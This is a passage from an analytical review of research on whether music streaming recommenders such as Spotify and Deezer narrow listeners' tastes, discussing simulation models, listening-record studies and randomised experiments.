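This kind of trap is called straddling. As Dolan describes it, the curator alternates between a good item that it has played so often that the listener has tired of it and a weak one that it plays just often enough to confirm is weak. The listener would enjoy the good item again after a break from it, but the curator never provides one.

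Knight thinks something similar happened to superhero films. On this account, Marvel's success produced data that justified making more similar films, until audiences got tired of them. The year 2025 was the first since 2011 in which no superhero film took more than $700 million worldwide. But audiences may also have stayed away because the later films were worse, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from box-office totals.

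### Why a less accurate recommender can do better

If accurate predictions keep the curator in the trap, errors might let it out. Knight tested this by adding random error to the curator's predictions. According to Dolan, Knight ran the simulation 1,000 times and averaged the outcomes. He tracked the exploration rate and expected discounted utility, which is the listener's total enjoyment over a long period, with later enjoyment counting for less. Enjoyment rose as the error increased from zero, peaked at a moderate level of error and then fell.

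Moderate error helps by giving overplayed favourites an occasional rest and giving unfamiliar music some of the hearings that people need before they can enjoy it. The benefit was clearer in versions with three or more items. In those versions, a perfectly accurate curator never played a new and potentially very enjoyable item often enough for the listener to develop a taste for it, but one that made mistakes sometimes did. Knight adds that a bigger catalogue makes the problem worse, because the curator can keep rotating a small set of familiar items and still score well on the usual metrics.

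The 0.6 and 0.3 example shows why an intermediate amount of error is best. Suppose the curator picks whichever style Marta enjoyed more the last time it played. With no error, it plays the familiar style forever and she gets 0.6 per play. If random mistakes make it play the other style 10% of the time, the new style needs five of these accidental plays to reach 0.7 and overtake the familiar one, which takes about 50 plays on average. After that, the curator plays the new style 90% of the time, and Marta's average settles at about 0.78.

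With an error rate of 1%, she would get there too, but only after about 500 plays. With an error rate of 50%, the curator chooses between the two styles at random, and her average is about 0.70. That is still higher than 0.6, but only because both styles are good. In a real catalogue, where Marta would dislike most of the music, picking at random would be much worse than playing her favourites.

This doesn't mean that error is valuable in itself. As Salvador notes, a platform could introduce variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. This should work better than noise, since the service could try unfamiliar music on an evening when Marta seemed receptive and keep at it long enough to matter. The title of Knight's summary makes the claim sound odder than it is. Precise predictions hurt the listener when they are combined with a goal that is too short-term.

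### How far to trust the argument

The model shows that a well-run service could bore its listeners, but it can't show that any service does. It contains no data on listeners and, as Salvador points out, no estimate of how many people cancel a subscription because the recommendations feel repetitive. Knight also says that Spotify's algorithm has become noticeably more conservative in recent years. That would fit the model, but the claim needs its own evidence.

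The most important assumption is that the curator controls everything the listener hears, as Knight's main example, hip-hop, shows. In 1973 Clive Campbell, later known as DJ Kool Herc, looped the percussion breaks from funk records at a party in the Bronx. Radio stations were reluctant to play the new music for years, even after "Rapper's Delight" became a hit in 1979, and hip-hop took two decades to become the best-selling genre in America. Knight imagines that an algorithm had controlled all music discovery in 1978. It recommends hip-hop to disco fans, engagement is low, and so it stops recommending the genre.

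The history can also support the opposite conclusion. Human curators in the 1970s turned hip-hop down, as the imaginary algorithm does, but it spread anyway because people heard it at parties and bought the records. No streaming service controls all discovery either. Marta also hears music through friends, at the cinema and in cafés. The argument is stronger for someone who gets nearly all her music from one app's programmed listening than for someone who uses the app mainly to play music she found elsewhere.

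Short-term engagement doesn't always favour the familiar, either. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, Li and Tuzhilin (2026) built a recommender that adds a curiosity score to the usual relevance score. The curiosity score depends on how far an item is from what the user already knows, how much the user knows about things close to it, and how big a gap the user has recently got used to. Curiosity rises with distance, then falls. Someone who knows nothing related to the item isn't curious about it, because they have no sense of what they are missing.

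In a large controlled experiment on a video-streaming platform in Asia, the new recommender increased click-through rate, video views and time spent compared with the existing one, and the company adopted it. In this experiment, recommending less familiar items improved the same sort of engagement measures that Knight blames for favouring the familiar. The gains were larger for people with longer viewing histories, which fits the idea that curiosity depends on some existing knowledge.

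The experiment involved video rather than music, and it contradicts Knight less than it first seems to. A curiosity score is high for things just beyond what a person knows, such as coladeira for someone who loves morna. Knight is worried about music so strange that people dislike it at first, as many rock fans disliked hip-hop, and the curiosity score for such music would be close to zero. Li and Tuzhilin distinguish curiosity, which is a viewer's wish to find out about an item, from exploration in the technical sense, where a system tries out an item because it lacks data on how the viewer will respond.

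Listeners can also break the loop by telling the service what they want. Spotify's written taste profiles can take in feedback in ordinary language, which gives the system information beyond people's reactions to its own picks. Fazelnia and colleagues found that requests for more of something worked, but that the profiles handled negation and short-term changes in taste poorly. Those weaknesses matter here because a listener who is tired of her favourites needs to be able to say "no morna for a while", which is both a negative and a temporary request.

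Knight's model predicts that systems built for short-term engagement will recommend a narrower range of music and bore people faster than human editors do. One proposed test would compare algorithmic playlists with curators' playlists and track people's responses at different levels of exposure. Another, which Dolan mentions, would use streaming records from before and after services introduced highly targeted recommendations. Following a taste through its whole cycle would take years, though. Researchers would also have to assign the playlists at random, because people who prefer edited playlists may already differ from other listeners.

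### Taste in whole music markets

Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, apply a similar idea of taste to national music markets. In their model, each encounter with music changes how a listener judges the next one, depending on the balance between the comfort of the familiar and the reward of the new. The mathematics comes from active inference, a cognitive science framework in which the mind constantly predicts what it will meet and revises its expectations when they are wrong. Di Matteo and Sacco also include the influence of other listeners and gatekeeping institutions, while Knight concentrates on how a curator affects a listener's taste.

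They simulated many such listeners at once and found that algorithmic curation sharply reduces the diversity of what people consume, but only once the curation passes a threshold. Cultural capital, roughly the knowledge and experience that make someone comfortable with the arts, protected listeners against becoming more alike. In markets where both curation and conformity were strong, the music on offer also became less varied, an effect that a model of one listener would not show.

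If there is a threshold, a study that finds no difference between people who use recommendations a little and people who use them slightly more would not show what happens to people who let the app choose all day. Knight's model, by contrast, gives no reason to expect light users to be safe.

Di Matteo and Sacco tested their framework against the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. This gives it some empirical grounding, which Knight's model lacks. But the four countries differ in language, size, wealth and musical history, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of algorithms, and the threshold remains a prediction.

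Their most important point for the debate about Spotify concerns revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. If taste adapts to whatever is available, the fact that people keep playing what a recommender gives them is a weak defence of it, because Marta would learn to be content with morna whether or not more varied music would have suited her better. But radio stations and record shops also shaped Marta's taste before she joined Spotify, so critics of recommenders need a reason for treating that earlier taste as the right standard.

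### Whether narrowing and under-exploration are one failure

Chaney and colleagues suggest that recommenders may impose the majority's taste on everyone and shut people into niches for the same reason, which is that they exploit a model of the user too heavily. Popularity ranking pushes everyone towards the same hits, and matrix factorisation pushes people towards others who resemble them on a few dimensions. Either way, people behave more alike than their real preferences would lead them to.

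Knight similarly connects the complaints about caution and narrowing, arguing that too little exploration leads to narrower taste. A service that is too cautious this year keeps a listener from developing tastes they would otherwise have had in ten years.

That holds only if Marta would explore more on her own than the algorithm does. Knight compares the short-sighted curator with a better one, whereas the complaint about narrowing is that Marta's taste is narrower than it would have been without recommendations. Without them, she might be as short-sighted as the algorithm and, like the man with his forty albums, pick the familiar 0.6 over the new 0.3 every evening. In that case the service explores too little but doesn't narrow her taste.

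The service can narrow her taste only if its recommendations replace something that would have broadened it, such as a friend's mixtape, a late-night radio show or an hour of browsing. The amount of narrowing therefore depends on what people would otherwise have listened to, which varies between listeners.

The remedies differ as well. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues used a statistical weighting technique meant to correct for the influence of past recommendations on the data. With repeated training, weighting could both make users less alike and increase their enjoyment. So at least part of the homogenisation came from uncorrected bias in data the system already had, and the service could fix that without playing anyone riskier songs. But weighting can only correct existing records. If Marta has never heard gamelan, the service has no record of her response to it, so it will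 have to play her some and risk a few skips.

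## Whether recommended listening is narrower than chosen listening

Streaming records show which songs a listener picked and which ones the service picked for them, but not what the listener's taste would have become without a recommender. If recommendations narrow people's tastes, the songs a service picks for someone should resemble each other more than the songs that person picks. Anderson and colleagues found that this was true for most listeners in Spotify's records.

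### Spotify in July 2019

The records cover the first 28 days of July 2019, when more than 100 million people played songs about 70 billion times. Free users can't always play the exact song they want, so the researchers restricted the main analysis to paying subscribers. They calculated two GS-scores for each subscriber, one from chosen plays and one from programmed plays. For the vast majority, the programmed plays were narrower. The researchers call the size of the difference striking, but they only chart everyone's two scores and don't report an average gap.

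Some of the gap could come from differences in the number of plays, because a GS-score based on few plays overstates how narrow the listening is. Suppose someone's true score is 0.5 for both kinds of listening, which means the average similarity between two of their plays is 0.25. In a sample of n plays, all of different songs, the expected square of the score is 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × 0.25. The score would be about 0.51 with a hundred plays and about 0.57 with ten. The bias therefore matters for people who rarely use recommendations, but it is too small to explain a large gap among people who use them every day.

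The gap between chosen and programmed listening was also smaller among older subscribers. Those aged 45 and over had narrower chosen listening and broader programmed listening than those aged 18 to 24. Lee and colleagues later found a similar decline on Deezer, where the breadth of chosen listening peaked in people's late twenties and then fell. A single month of data can't show whether people's habits narrow with age or older generations always listened more narrowly.

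### Why the gap doesn't prove narrowing

Anderson and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Recommendations may push people towards narrower listening, or people may use recommendations when they want songs that go together and choose for themselves when they want to explore. Marta's bedtime radio station, for example, is supposed to be narrow. If Spotify had no radio feature, she might fall asleep to a morna album instead, and her listening would be just as narrow.

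Some evidence suggests that people use recommendations in different situations from music they choose themselves. *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (Shakespeare and Roth, 2021) found that Deezer users who pick nearly everything themselves tend to be more active in the evening, while those who rely more on recommendations favour the daytime. Orange's *Music recommendation algorithms* describes a five-month study of 4,000 users of a streaming service by three sociologists at the French telecoms company. Blues, jazz and dance seemed particularly suited to recommended listening, partly because people often play them in the background. Someone playing quiet blues at dinner doesn't want an abrupt change of style.

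Roth distinguishes algorithms that read our minds, helping us find what we already wanted, from algorithms that change our minds. Shakespeare and Roth treat the Spotify result as evidence of the second kind. But an algorithm that correctly predicted when a listener wanted an evening of morna would produce the same gap between recommended and chosen listening.

The gap doesn't show that recommendations make a person's listening narrower overall. Suppose Marta divides her own plays equally between a morna and an unrelated death metal track, for a GS-score of 0.71, and the service repeatedly plays her a single gamelan piece, unrelated to both. Her programmed listening scores 1, the narrowest possible. But if all three pieces get the same number of plays, her combined score is 1/√3, or 0.58, so she listens more broadly than she would have on her own. This is an extreme case, since real recommendations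 usually resemble what a person already plays, but the combined score depends on how similar the recommended songs are to the person's own choices as well as to each other.

Spotify's programmed category also includes curated playlists. A playlist of 1980s hits or piano music is narrow by design, whoever compiles it, while Marta's library has no such theme. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing themed playlists with whole music collections, which has little to do with personalisation.

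### People whose listening broadened

If recommendations gradually narrow people's taste, the effect should appear over time. Anderson and colleagues compared subscribers' listening in July 2018 with each of the following twelve months. People's GS-scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for neighbouring months. If noise alone kept the neighbouring-month correlation below 1, the correlation between people's underlying breadth in the two Julys was about 0.56/0.72, or 0.78. Extreme generalists and specialists were especially likely to stay as they were.

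The researchers conclude that breadth is an inherent trait, but a high correlation shows only that people stayed in roughly the same order of breadth. If everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount, the correlation would be the same. The main comparison over time also ranks people against others with similar activity, which removes any change they all share.

To see how individuals changed, the researchers split users into those whose listening had broadened over the year and those whose listening had narrowed. Users whose listening had broadened got more of their music from their own libraries than the others did, and less from every kind of programmed source, including radio, editorial playlists and charts. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a move away from algorithmic listening, but their graph compares the sources of the two groups' streams only in July 2019, at the end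 of the year. It doesn't show how much each person's use of recommendations had changed since 2018.

Even if people's listening did broaden as they used fewer recommendations, it's unclear what caused what. Using fewer recommendations might have freed them to explore. Or a new friend might have given them a list of albums to search for, which would both broaden their listening and raise the share they chose themselves. *Familiarizing with Music* found that Deezer users who are curious about unfamiliar styles discover more new music, and curiosity might also lead them to search more.

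### Breadth, cancellations and subscriptions

Spotify has a commercial reason to care about breadth, because generalists were much more likely to stay and to pay. Among the least active subscribers in July 2018, the share of specialists who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, compared with 5 points above for generalists. The gap was smaller among highly active subscribers, with specialists 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below.

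The pattern for free users was similar. Among the most active, the share who had bought a subscription a year later was 38 points above average for extreme generalists and 3 points above for extreme specialists. The gap was smaller among less active users, who seldom subscribed anyway. For cancellations, the gap between generalists and specialists was largest among people who hardly used the service.

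Anderson and colleagues adjusted for how many songs people played, but they don't claim that breadth caused people to stay. Broad listening may simply be a sign that someone loves music. Someone who subscribes to hear one new album will look like a specialist and may well leave when they tire of it, whatever the service recommends. Knight's argument lacks an estimate of how many people cancel because the recommendations bore them, and these figures don't provide one, though they do give Spotify a reason to find out.

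### The one-week ranking test

The only experiment in the paper tested how generalists and specialists respond to different ways of ranking songs. It ran for a week on 540,000 free users who played Spotify's seven "All Out" playlists, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each user, an algorithm picked 70 to 100 of the more than 400 songs for that decade, and the app played songs at random from that selection.

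The researchers randomly assigned users to one of three rankings. One started with the most popular songs. Another, the relevance ranking, started with the songs closest to the user's average position in the embedding. The third used a neural network trained on past listening to predict whether the user would finish a song.

| Change in ranking | Listeners | Streams | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity to relevance | Generalists | +10.0% | +4.7% |
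| Popularity to relevance | Specialists | +25.7% | +2.9% |
| Relevance to neural network | Generalists | +1.8% | +0.9% |
| Relevance to neural network | Specialists | +1.3% | −9.8% |

Ranking by relevance increased streams faster than skips, so skips per stream fell by about 5% for generalists and 18% for specialists. Anderson and colleagues describe the extra skips as a drawback of ranking by relevance, but it was better for both groups on these measures.

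It may have helped specialists more because their average position is a good guide to what they like. If Marta plays morna and death metal equally, her average lies halfway between them, and the songs closest to it may be neither. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neural network also had information about listeners' favourite genres and raised generalists' streams by only another 1.8%.

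The experiment shows that a service judging itself by this week's streams has the strongest incentive to recommend closely matched songs to listeners whose taste is already narrow. It measured streams and skips, but didn't measure whether anyone's listening became narrower afterwards. It also didn't involve chosen listening, because all three rankings produced recommendations.

### Algorithms and editors on Deezer

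Research on Deezer addresses one weakness of the Spotify study by separating algorithmic recommendations from editorial ones. Villermet and colleagues examined about 51 million plays by 8,639 randomly selected French subscribers during 2019. They counted a play as algorithmic if it came from a feature such as Flow, Deezer's continuous personalised mix, and as editorial if it came from a playlist compiled by Deezer's staff. They counted all other plays as chosen. Subscribers chose 79% of their plays, algorithms supplied 14% and editors 7%.

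The researchers then divided subscribers into four groups by how they found their music. They compare these groups to income brackets, which also have no natural boundaries. For each group, the table shows the typical mix, the number of different songs members played per 100 plays over the year, and how much of their listening went to the 73 most popular artists.

| Group | Subscribers | Chosen / algorithmic / editorial | Different songs per 100 plays | Plays going to the top 73 artists |
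|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on algorithms | 989 | 36% / 58% / 6% | 39 | 17% |
| Rely more on editors | 655 | 55% / 7% / 38% | 41 | 29% |
| Mostly choose | 1,614 | 70% / 23% / 7% | 38 | 22% |
| Choose nearly everything | 5,381 | 94% / 2% / 4% | 28 | 29% |

People who chose nearly all of their music had the most repetitive listening, and people who relied on algorithms played the top 73 artists the least. Neither result fits the idea that algorithms play the same few hits to the people who rely on them most.

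Each group was also more repetitive when using its main way of finding music than when using the others. Villermet and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, in which people return to favourites in their usual mode and explore in the rest. The pattern may mostly reflect how repetition is measured, since the repetition ratio falls as plays accumulate (a lower ratio means more repetition) and people have the most plays in their main mode.

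Their results on popularity are harder to dismiss. They sorted artists into four bands with equal numbers of plays, so that the first contained the top 73 artists and the fourth more than 160,000. With the bands numbered from 1 for the most popular artists to 4 for the least, the average was 2.68 for algorithmic plays, 2.49 for chosen ones and 2.23 for editorial ones. Algorithms favoured less popular artists and editors favoured stars in every group of listeners, even among people who usually preferred the opposite. The difference between algorithms and editors therefore doesn't come only from differences between the people who use them.

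The Orange study found much the same for users' first plays of a song. Algorithmic recommendations led people to lesser-known artists more than browsing an artist's discography did, and browsing did so more than editorial recommendations or charts. But users replayed songs they had discovered through algorithms less often than other songs. Perhaps users liked these songs less, or didn't notice them playing in the background.

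Spotify's programmed category combines two sources. On Deezer, at least, one of them plays more popular music than people choose for themselves, and the other plays less popular music. But the Deezer finding is about popularity, and the Spotify study measured similarity, so the two studies don't contradict each other. For example, an algorithm could play Marta a hundred obscure singers who all sound like Évora, which would score well on Deezer's measure and badly on Spotify's.

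Villermet and colleagues chose not to measure similarity. They argue that embeddings are good at finding songs close to a given song, but that comparing the distance between metal and jazz with the distance between jazz and classical may mean little. They also point out that people with several separate interests have no single centre. Genre labels are a problem too. Manuel Moussallam, a Deezer researcher and co-author, says in Koppe (2021), *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?*, that classifying the French star Maître Gims as pop or as rap can change the results considerably. These are good reasons to be cautious about any measure of breadth, but popularity is a poor substitute for similarity if the complaint is that everything sounds alike.

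The researchers suggest the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles" to convey that the effect of recommendations depends on the listener and the kind of recommendation. Co-author Thomas Louail, quoted by Koppe, said the results rule out both the theory that automated recommendations always restrict what people hear and the theory that they always broaden it. He added that the team didn't yet know what listeners wanted or in what situations they used recommendations. Without that information, the team could compare groups of listeners but couldn't say how recommendations had affected them.

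### French radio as a yardstick

People got music from radio long before streaming, so radio is a sensible standard for judging recommendations. Villermet and colleagues collected a year of broadcast logs from 39 French stations. Somewhat more than half of the stations they compared in detail played fewer than ten different songs per 100 plays, far fewer than any group of streaming subscribers played. Two public stations with eclectic programming, FIP and France Musique, repeated songs less than any of those groups did.

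The ratio makes radio look more repetitive than it is, though, because stations broadcast all day. A station that plays twelve songs an hour makes about 105,000 plays a year. At four different songs per 100 plays, that is about 4,200 different songs, compared with about 2,300 for the average subscriber, who makes 5,900 plays at 39 different songs per 100. But nobody listens to a station all day, and hit stations play current singles far more than anything else, so a regular listener might still hear less variety than a Deezer subscriber.

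The music subscribers played was about as popular as the average station's. This comparison is also a little unfair to radio, because the researchers left out the 17% of broadcast songs that they couldn't match to music their subscribers had played, and those songs were probably obscure.

In the Orange study, 4,000 users together streamed about nine times as many different songs in five months as all French radio stations broadcast in a year. But the average user played 1,149 different songs, and a quarter played no more than 359.

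### When a recommended song becomes a chosen one

Shakespeare and Roth followed Deezer users for longer and measured how similar the songs they played were. They started with about 13,000 people who had joined in September 2017 and kept the 2,701 who, over about two years, never went more than ten days without listening. The data therefore cover only regular users and leave out anyone who lost interest and quit.

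People who chose nearly everything themselves played about 15 different songs per 100 plays, compared with 23 for those who relied most on algorithms. Both groups averaged around 19,000 plays, so the first group heard roughly 2,800 different songs each and the second roughly 4,400. The average distance between two of a person's songs, in an embedding where songs that sound less alike are farther apart, was 0.28 for the first group and 0.30 for the second.

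Shakespeare and Roth conclude that algorithmic content makes people's listening more diverse, but a difference of 0.02 is tiny, and people who already had broad tastes may have been more willing to let an algorithm choose. The result does count against the idea that heavy users of recommendations end up listening to a markedly narrower range of music than everyone else. Shakespeare and Roth compared different people's whole listening, whereas Anderson and colleagues compared two parts of the same Spotify user's listening. Someone's recommended songs could therefore be narrower than their chosen ones even if people who use recommendations listen more broadly overall.

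The most useful part of the Deezer study tracks songs that began as recommendations. For example, Discover Weekly might play Marta a song by Oumou Sangaré, which she saves and plays 29 more times from her library. This would be recorded as one programmed play and 29 chosen ones, even though she might never have heard the song without the recommendation.

Shakespeare and Roth measured how often users later chose to play songs that the algorithm had introduced to them. Each song a user later chose counted as 1 if the algorithm had played it to them once, and as less if it had played it several times (a half for four plays). They divided the total by the number of songs the algorithm had introduced to that user. The result was 0.25 for people who chose nearly everything they played and 0.09 for those who relied most on algorithms. Shakespeare and Roth think that the second group often listens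 on autopilot, as people do with the radio. Those users still received so many recommendations that the songs they kept substantially changed their libraries.

When the researchers credited each play to the source that had introduced the song, every group's measured reliance on algorithms and editors rose. It rose most among people who already relied on them most.

This is a serious problem for any study that uses chosen listening to estimate what people would play without recommendations. If recommendations have made Marta's library more varied, that variety is counted as her own choice, and the recommender looks worse than it is. If they have filled her library with more and more morna, the comparison won't show that narrowing, because it also affects the music she chooses. The gap between her chosen and programmed listening might even shrink as the recommender narrowed her taste.

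People's choices also depend on what the service lets them do. Anderson and colleagues found that chosen listening was much more diverse among Spotify's paying subscribers than among its free users. They attribute the difference to restrictions on the free version, so it doesn't show that free users have narrower taste.

### What later records add

All these comparisons use data from 2019 or earlier, before Spotify let people describe in ordinary words the playlist they wanted. More recent studies offer less direct evidence. Lee and colleagues, using Deezer records from March 2023, measured the breadth of each person's listening only for music they chose themselves. They found that people in larger French and Brazilian towns, whose chosen listening was broader, got a slightly smaller share of their music from algorithms. That is consistent with the Spotify results, but the effect was small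 and city dwellers differ from other people in many ways.

For *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (2026), Malik and Morrow analysed 5,000 of Spotify's editorial and AI-generated playlists in February 2025. The playlists came from seven English-speaking countries and contained 2.27 million tracks. The AI playlists contained a quarter as many different tracks as the editorial ones. They were also very similar from country to country and favoured established American artists.

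This appears to be the opposite of the Deezer result, where algorithms led people away from stars. But Malik and Morrow counted tracks on playlists, while Villermet and colleagues counted what subscribers played, on another service and six years earlier. Malik and Morrow's article also doesn't give the number of playlists of each kind, and a smaller set of AI playlists would contain fewer tracks anyway. The finding matters to Australian musicians trying to get heard, but we can learn little from it about Marta's listening. She might hear more variety from one personalised playlist than from an editorial one, even if the editorial playlists contain more tracks in total.

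Some of the disagreement may come from the scale at which researchers measure listening. *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption* (Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth, 2025) examines effects that differ by scale. For example, if a listener starts a radio station from a different song every night, each session may be narrower than an evening of her own library on shuffle, but over a month the stations could take her through more styles than her library contains. Anderson and colleagues combined 28 days of listening, so their result doesn't depend on single sessions being narrow. However, 28 days is short compared with the years over which taste might change.

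## What changes when people get personalised recommendations or take up streaming

Listening records can't show how someone would have listened without a recommender, but a randomised experiment, such as an A/B test, can come closer. It assigns recommendations to listeners by chance alone, so a clear difference between large groups afterwards must come from the recommendations.

An experiment that compares users of the same streaming service can't show how streaming affects someone who used to buy CDs, because a subscription gives that person tens of millions of songs as well as a recommender. They might listen more broadly on Spotify than they did with CDs, but more narrowly than they would with the same catalogue and only a search box.

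### Personalised podcasts against popular ones

The most direct experiment on a music service is the podcast study by Holtz and colleagues. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, it covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home page. For just under half, a neural network chose the podcasts based on the user's music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their own gender, age group and country.

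Personalisation got more people listening to podcasts. About 4.8% of the users who saw popular podcasts played at least one during the fortnight, compared with about 6.5% of those who saw personalised picks. Podcast streams per user rose by 28.9%.

Among those who listened, average entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalised picks (0.55 instead of 0.62). Intragroup diversity was 6% higher, so listeners differed more from each other. Both results make sense if a list of national favourites mixes comedy, news and true crime, while a personalised list leans towards one or two of these.

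### Comparing the same kind of people

The figure for individual diversity has a selection problem. Randomisation made the two full groups alike, but not the subsets who played a podcast. About 27% of the listeners in the personalised group wouldn't have played anything if they had seen the popular list. They may have had narrower interests to begin with, like someone who would only try a podcast about heavy metal. If these extra listeners had an average entropy of about 0.35, they would account for the whole gap, even if personalisation didn't change anyone else's range.

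To deal with this, Holtz and colleagues used principal stratification, a statistical method that groups people by what they would do under each condition. "Always-takers" would play a podcast whichever list they saw, "compliers" would play one only if they saw personalised picks, and "never-takers" wouldn't play one either way. The fair comparison is between always-takers who saw the popular list and those who saw the personalised one.

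Everyone in the popular group who played a podcast counts as an always-taker. Those who played one in the personalised group are a mixture of always-takers and compliers. The researchers couldn't tell which were which, so they used each user's age, gender and length of time on Spotify to estimate the probability that they were an always-taker. For example, if 6% of 30-year-old women with five-year-old accounts play a podcast when they see the popular list, and 8% do when they see the personalised one, then a woman like this who plays a podcast in the personalised group has a 75% chance of being an always-taker. She can count as three-quarters of one in the average.

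By this method's estimate, personalisation lowered the entropy of always-takers by 11.3% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 12.3%). The increase in streams came entirely from compliers, who played about 1.5 podcasts each. Always-takers played slightly fewer podcasts than they would have with the popular list.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody would play a podcast from the popular list but ignore the personalised one, although someone who would ignore ten careful matches might well play a famous comedy show. The second is that always-takers, who would play a podcast from either list, and compliers, who would play one only from the personalised list, would have equally varied listening on average if they were the same age and gender and had equally old accounts. This is a strong assumption, because always-takers may be more curious than compliers, and age, gender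 and account age are poor guides to curiosity. It therefore isn't surprising that the adjusted figure of 11.3% is so close to the raw 11.5%, and the small difference isn't much reassurance.

The small number of plays also makes the fall in diversity hard to interpret. Listeners who saw the popular list averaged only about 1.6 podcast streams over the fortnight. When someone plays a single podcast, their entropy depends entirely on how many categories its maker assigned to it. One category gives an entropy of 0, and four give 1.39. Some of the measured fall in diversity may therefore come from listeners playing podcasts with fewer category tags, and Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much.

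### Spillover and fading

The two groups saw different podcasts only on the home page, so differences in what they played from elsewhere in the app might show that recommendations affect what people look for. The personalised group had 10.5% more streams from search, the library and other places outside the home page. Among people who played podcasts from those places, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalised group, compared with 17.7% lower for podcasts played from the home page.

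The 3.3% figure has the same selection problem, and Holtz and colleagues don't treat it as causal. It may simply reflect people discovering a series on the home page and then playing the next episode from their library.

The researchers followed users until mid-July. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that people return to their usual habits when personalised recommendations stop, so a company that dislikes the results can correct course. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found little effect on political opinions on YouTube in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, so brief exposure may have little effect in other areas too.

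But the podcast experiment was a very mild intervention. The ten recommendations stayed the same for the whole fortnight, and the shelf disappeared as soon as the user played or followed any podcast. The effect faded, which shows that one set of suggestions didn't change people's habits for long, but critics of recommenders worry about thousands of suggestions over many years.

### Why podcasts are imperfect evidence about music

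The participants had no history with podcasts on Spotify, whereas Marta has decades of favourite records. A recommender can probably influence a newcomer more easily than someone who already knows what she likes. Music listeners also play far more items than podcast listeners. A song lasts a few minutes, so a bad recommendation wastes little of Marta's time. She may play a good one fifty times, which hardly anyone does with a podcast episode.

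These differences suggest that the effect on music might be smaller, but it could also be larger, because the experiment had no feedback loop. Spotify didn't update the podcast recommendations, so what people played during the fortnight never influenced what they saw next. The experiment therefore leaves out the feedback through which recommenders made users steadily more alike in simulations by Chaney and colleagues.

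The control group also received recommendations, so the study shows that personalised podcast suggestions can produce narrower listening than a list of hits, but not that they produce narrower listening than no suggestions at all. The comparison with no suggestions is closer to what people mean when they say that an algorithm has narrowed their taste.

Holtz and colleagues cite one experiment on a news site that had a similar result. Claussen, Peukert and Sen found that personalisation reduced the diversity of what each person read, including in sections that the site hadn't personalised.

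### A shop where the opposite happened

A large experiment in retail produced nearly the reverse pattern. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied more than 1.1 million visitors to a major North American retailer's Canadian website over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item, another tenth saw products also bought by people who had bought it, and the rest saw no recommendations.

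Both panels increased the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined, meaning sales became more concentrated on popular types of product. The Gini coefficient for individual shoppers barely changed, and the small differences pointed towards broader shopping. However, individual scores had little room to differ. Most buyers bought only one item during the fortnight, and the calculation included every type of product on the site, so nearly everyone scored about 0.998 out of a maximum of 1.

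Lee and Hosanagar looked at which types of product shared customers to find out how sales could become more concentrated without individuals shopping more narrowly. The best-selling type accounted for 2.2% of purchases without recommendations and 5.6% with the panel based on purchases. The average number of other types sharing customers with each of the top five rose from 36 to 52. Shoppers were trying more kinds of product, but the same ones as each other. Fleder and Hosanagar had already used a model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) to show that this was possible.

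Less popular products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained even more, so the less popular ones had a smaller share of a bigger total. A little-known musician could similarly gain listeners from a recommender while losing share to more popular ones.

### Why the experiments disagree

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two experiments' results may differ because of the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because podcast following became less concentrated on a measure similar to the one Lee and Hosanagar used for products. Holtz and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient for how people's follows were spread over the 200 leading podcasts fell from 0.588 with popular picks to 0.450 with personalised ones.

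The difference between the control groups may matter more. In the podcast experiment, control users of the same age group, gender and country all saw the same ten hits, so almost any personalised list would spread listeners across more podcasts. In the shop, the control group saw no recommendations and found products by themselves. A recommender with a mild bias towards popular items could make consumption less concentrated than a bestseller list does but more concentrated than unaided browsing does, so the two findings about aggregate diversity are compatible.

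The quality of the recommender may also matter. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time. The improvements increased total viewing and the share of it that came from recommendations. They also moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

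Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it can't predict what someone would like best. Hits are a safe guess, and the service has plenty of data about them. A better recommender needs less data to predict that a viewer would prefer something less famous. This helps moderately popular titles most, because hits already reach the people who want them, and obscure titles still have too few viewers for the recommender to learn from.

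The researchers expect the same to happen in other markets with mature recommenders, including music. That would fit Villermet and colleagues' finding that Deezer's algorithms played artists who were less popular than those subscribers chose themselves. It might also explain part of the contrast with the shop, which used a standard form of collaborative filtering in 2013. But the Netflix result is about aggregate diversity, so it doesn't show whether individual viewers watched a wider range.

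### What happened when people took up Spotify

Researchers can't randomly assign people to take up streaming, so they have to compare people who took it up with similar people who didn't. Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018), in *Changing Their Tune*, used data from a service that logs what its members play on many programs and devices, including iTunes and Spotify. They identified 507 people who started using Spotify during a study period of just over a year from May 2014. They matched 448 of them with people who had similar listening habits and backgrounds but didn't start using Spotify.

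The researchers then used difference in differences, which compares the changes in the two groups. Suppose a new Spotify user goes from playing 30 artists a week to 42, while her match goes from 30 to 32 over the same weeks. The estimated effect of taking up Spotify is ten artists a week, because she would probably have added two of the extra twelve anyway.

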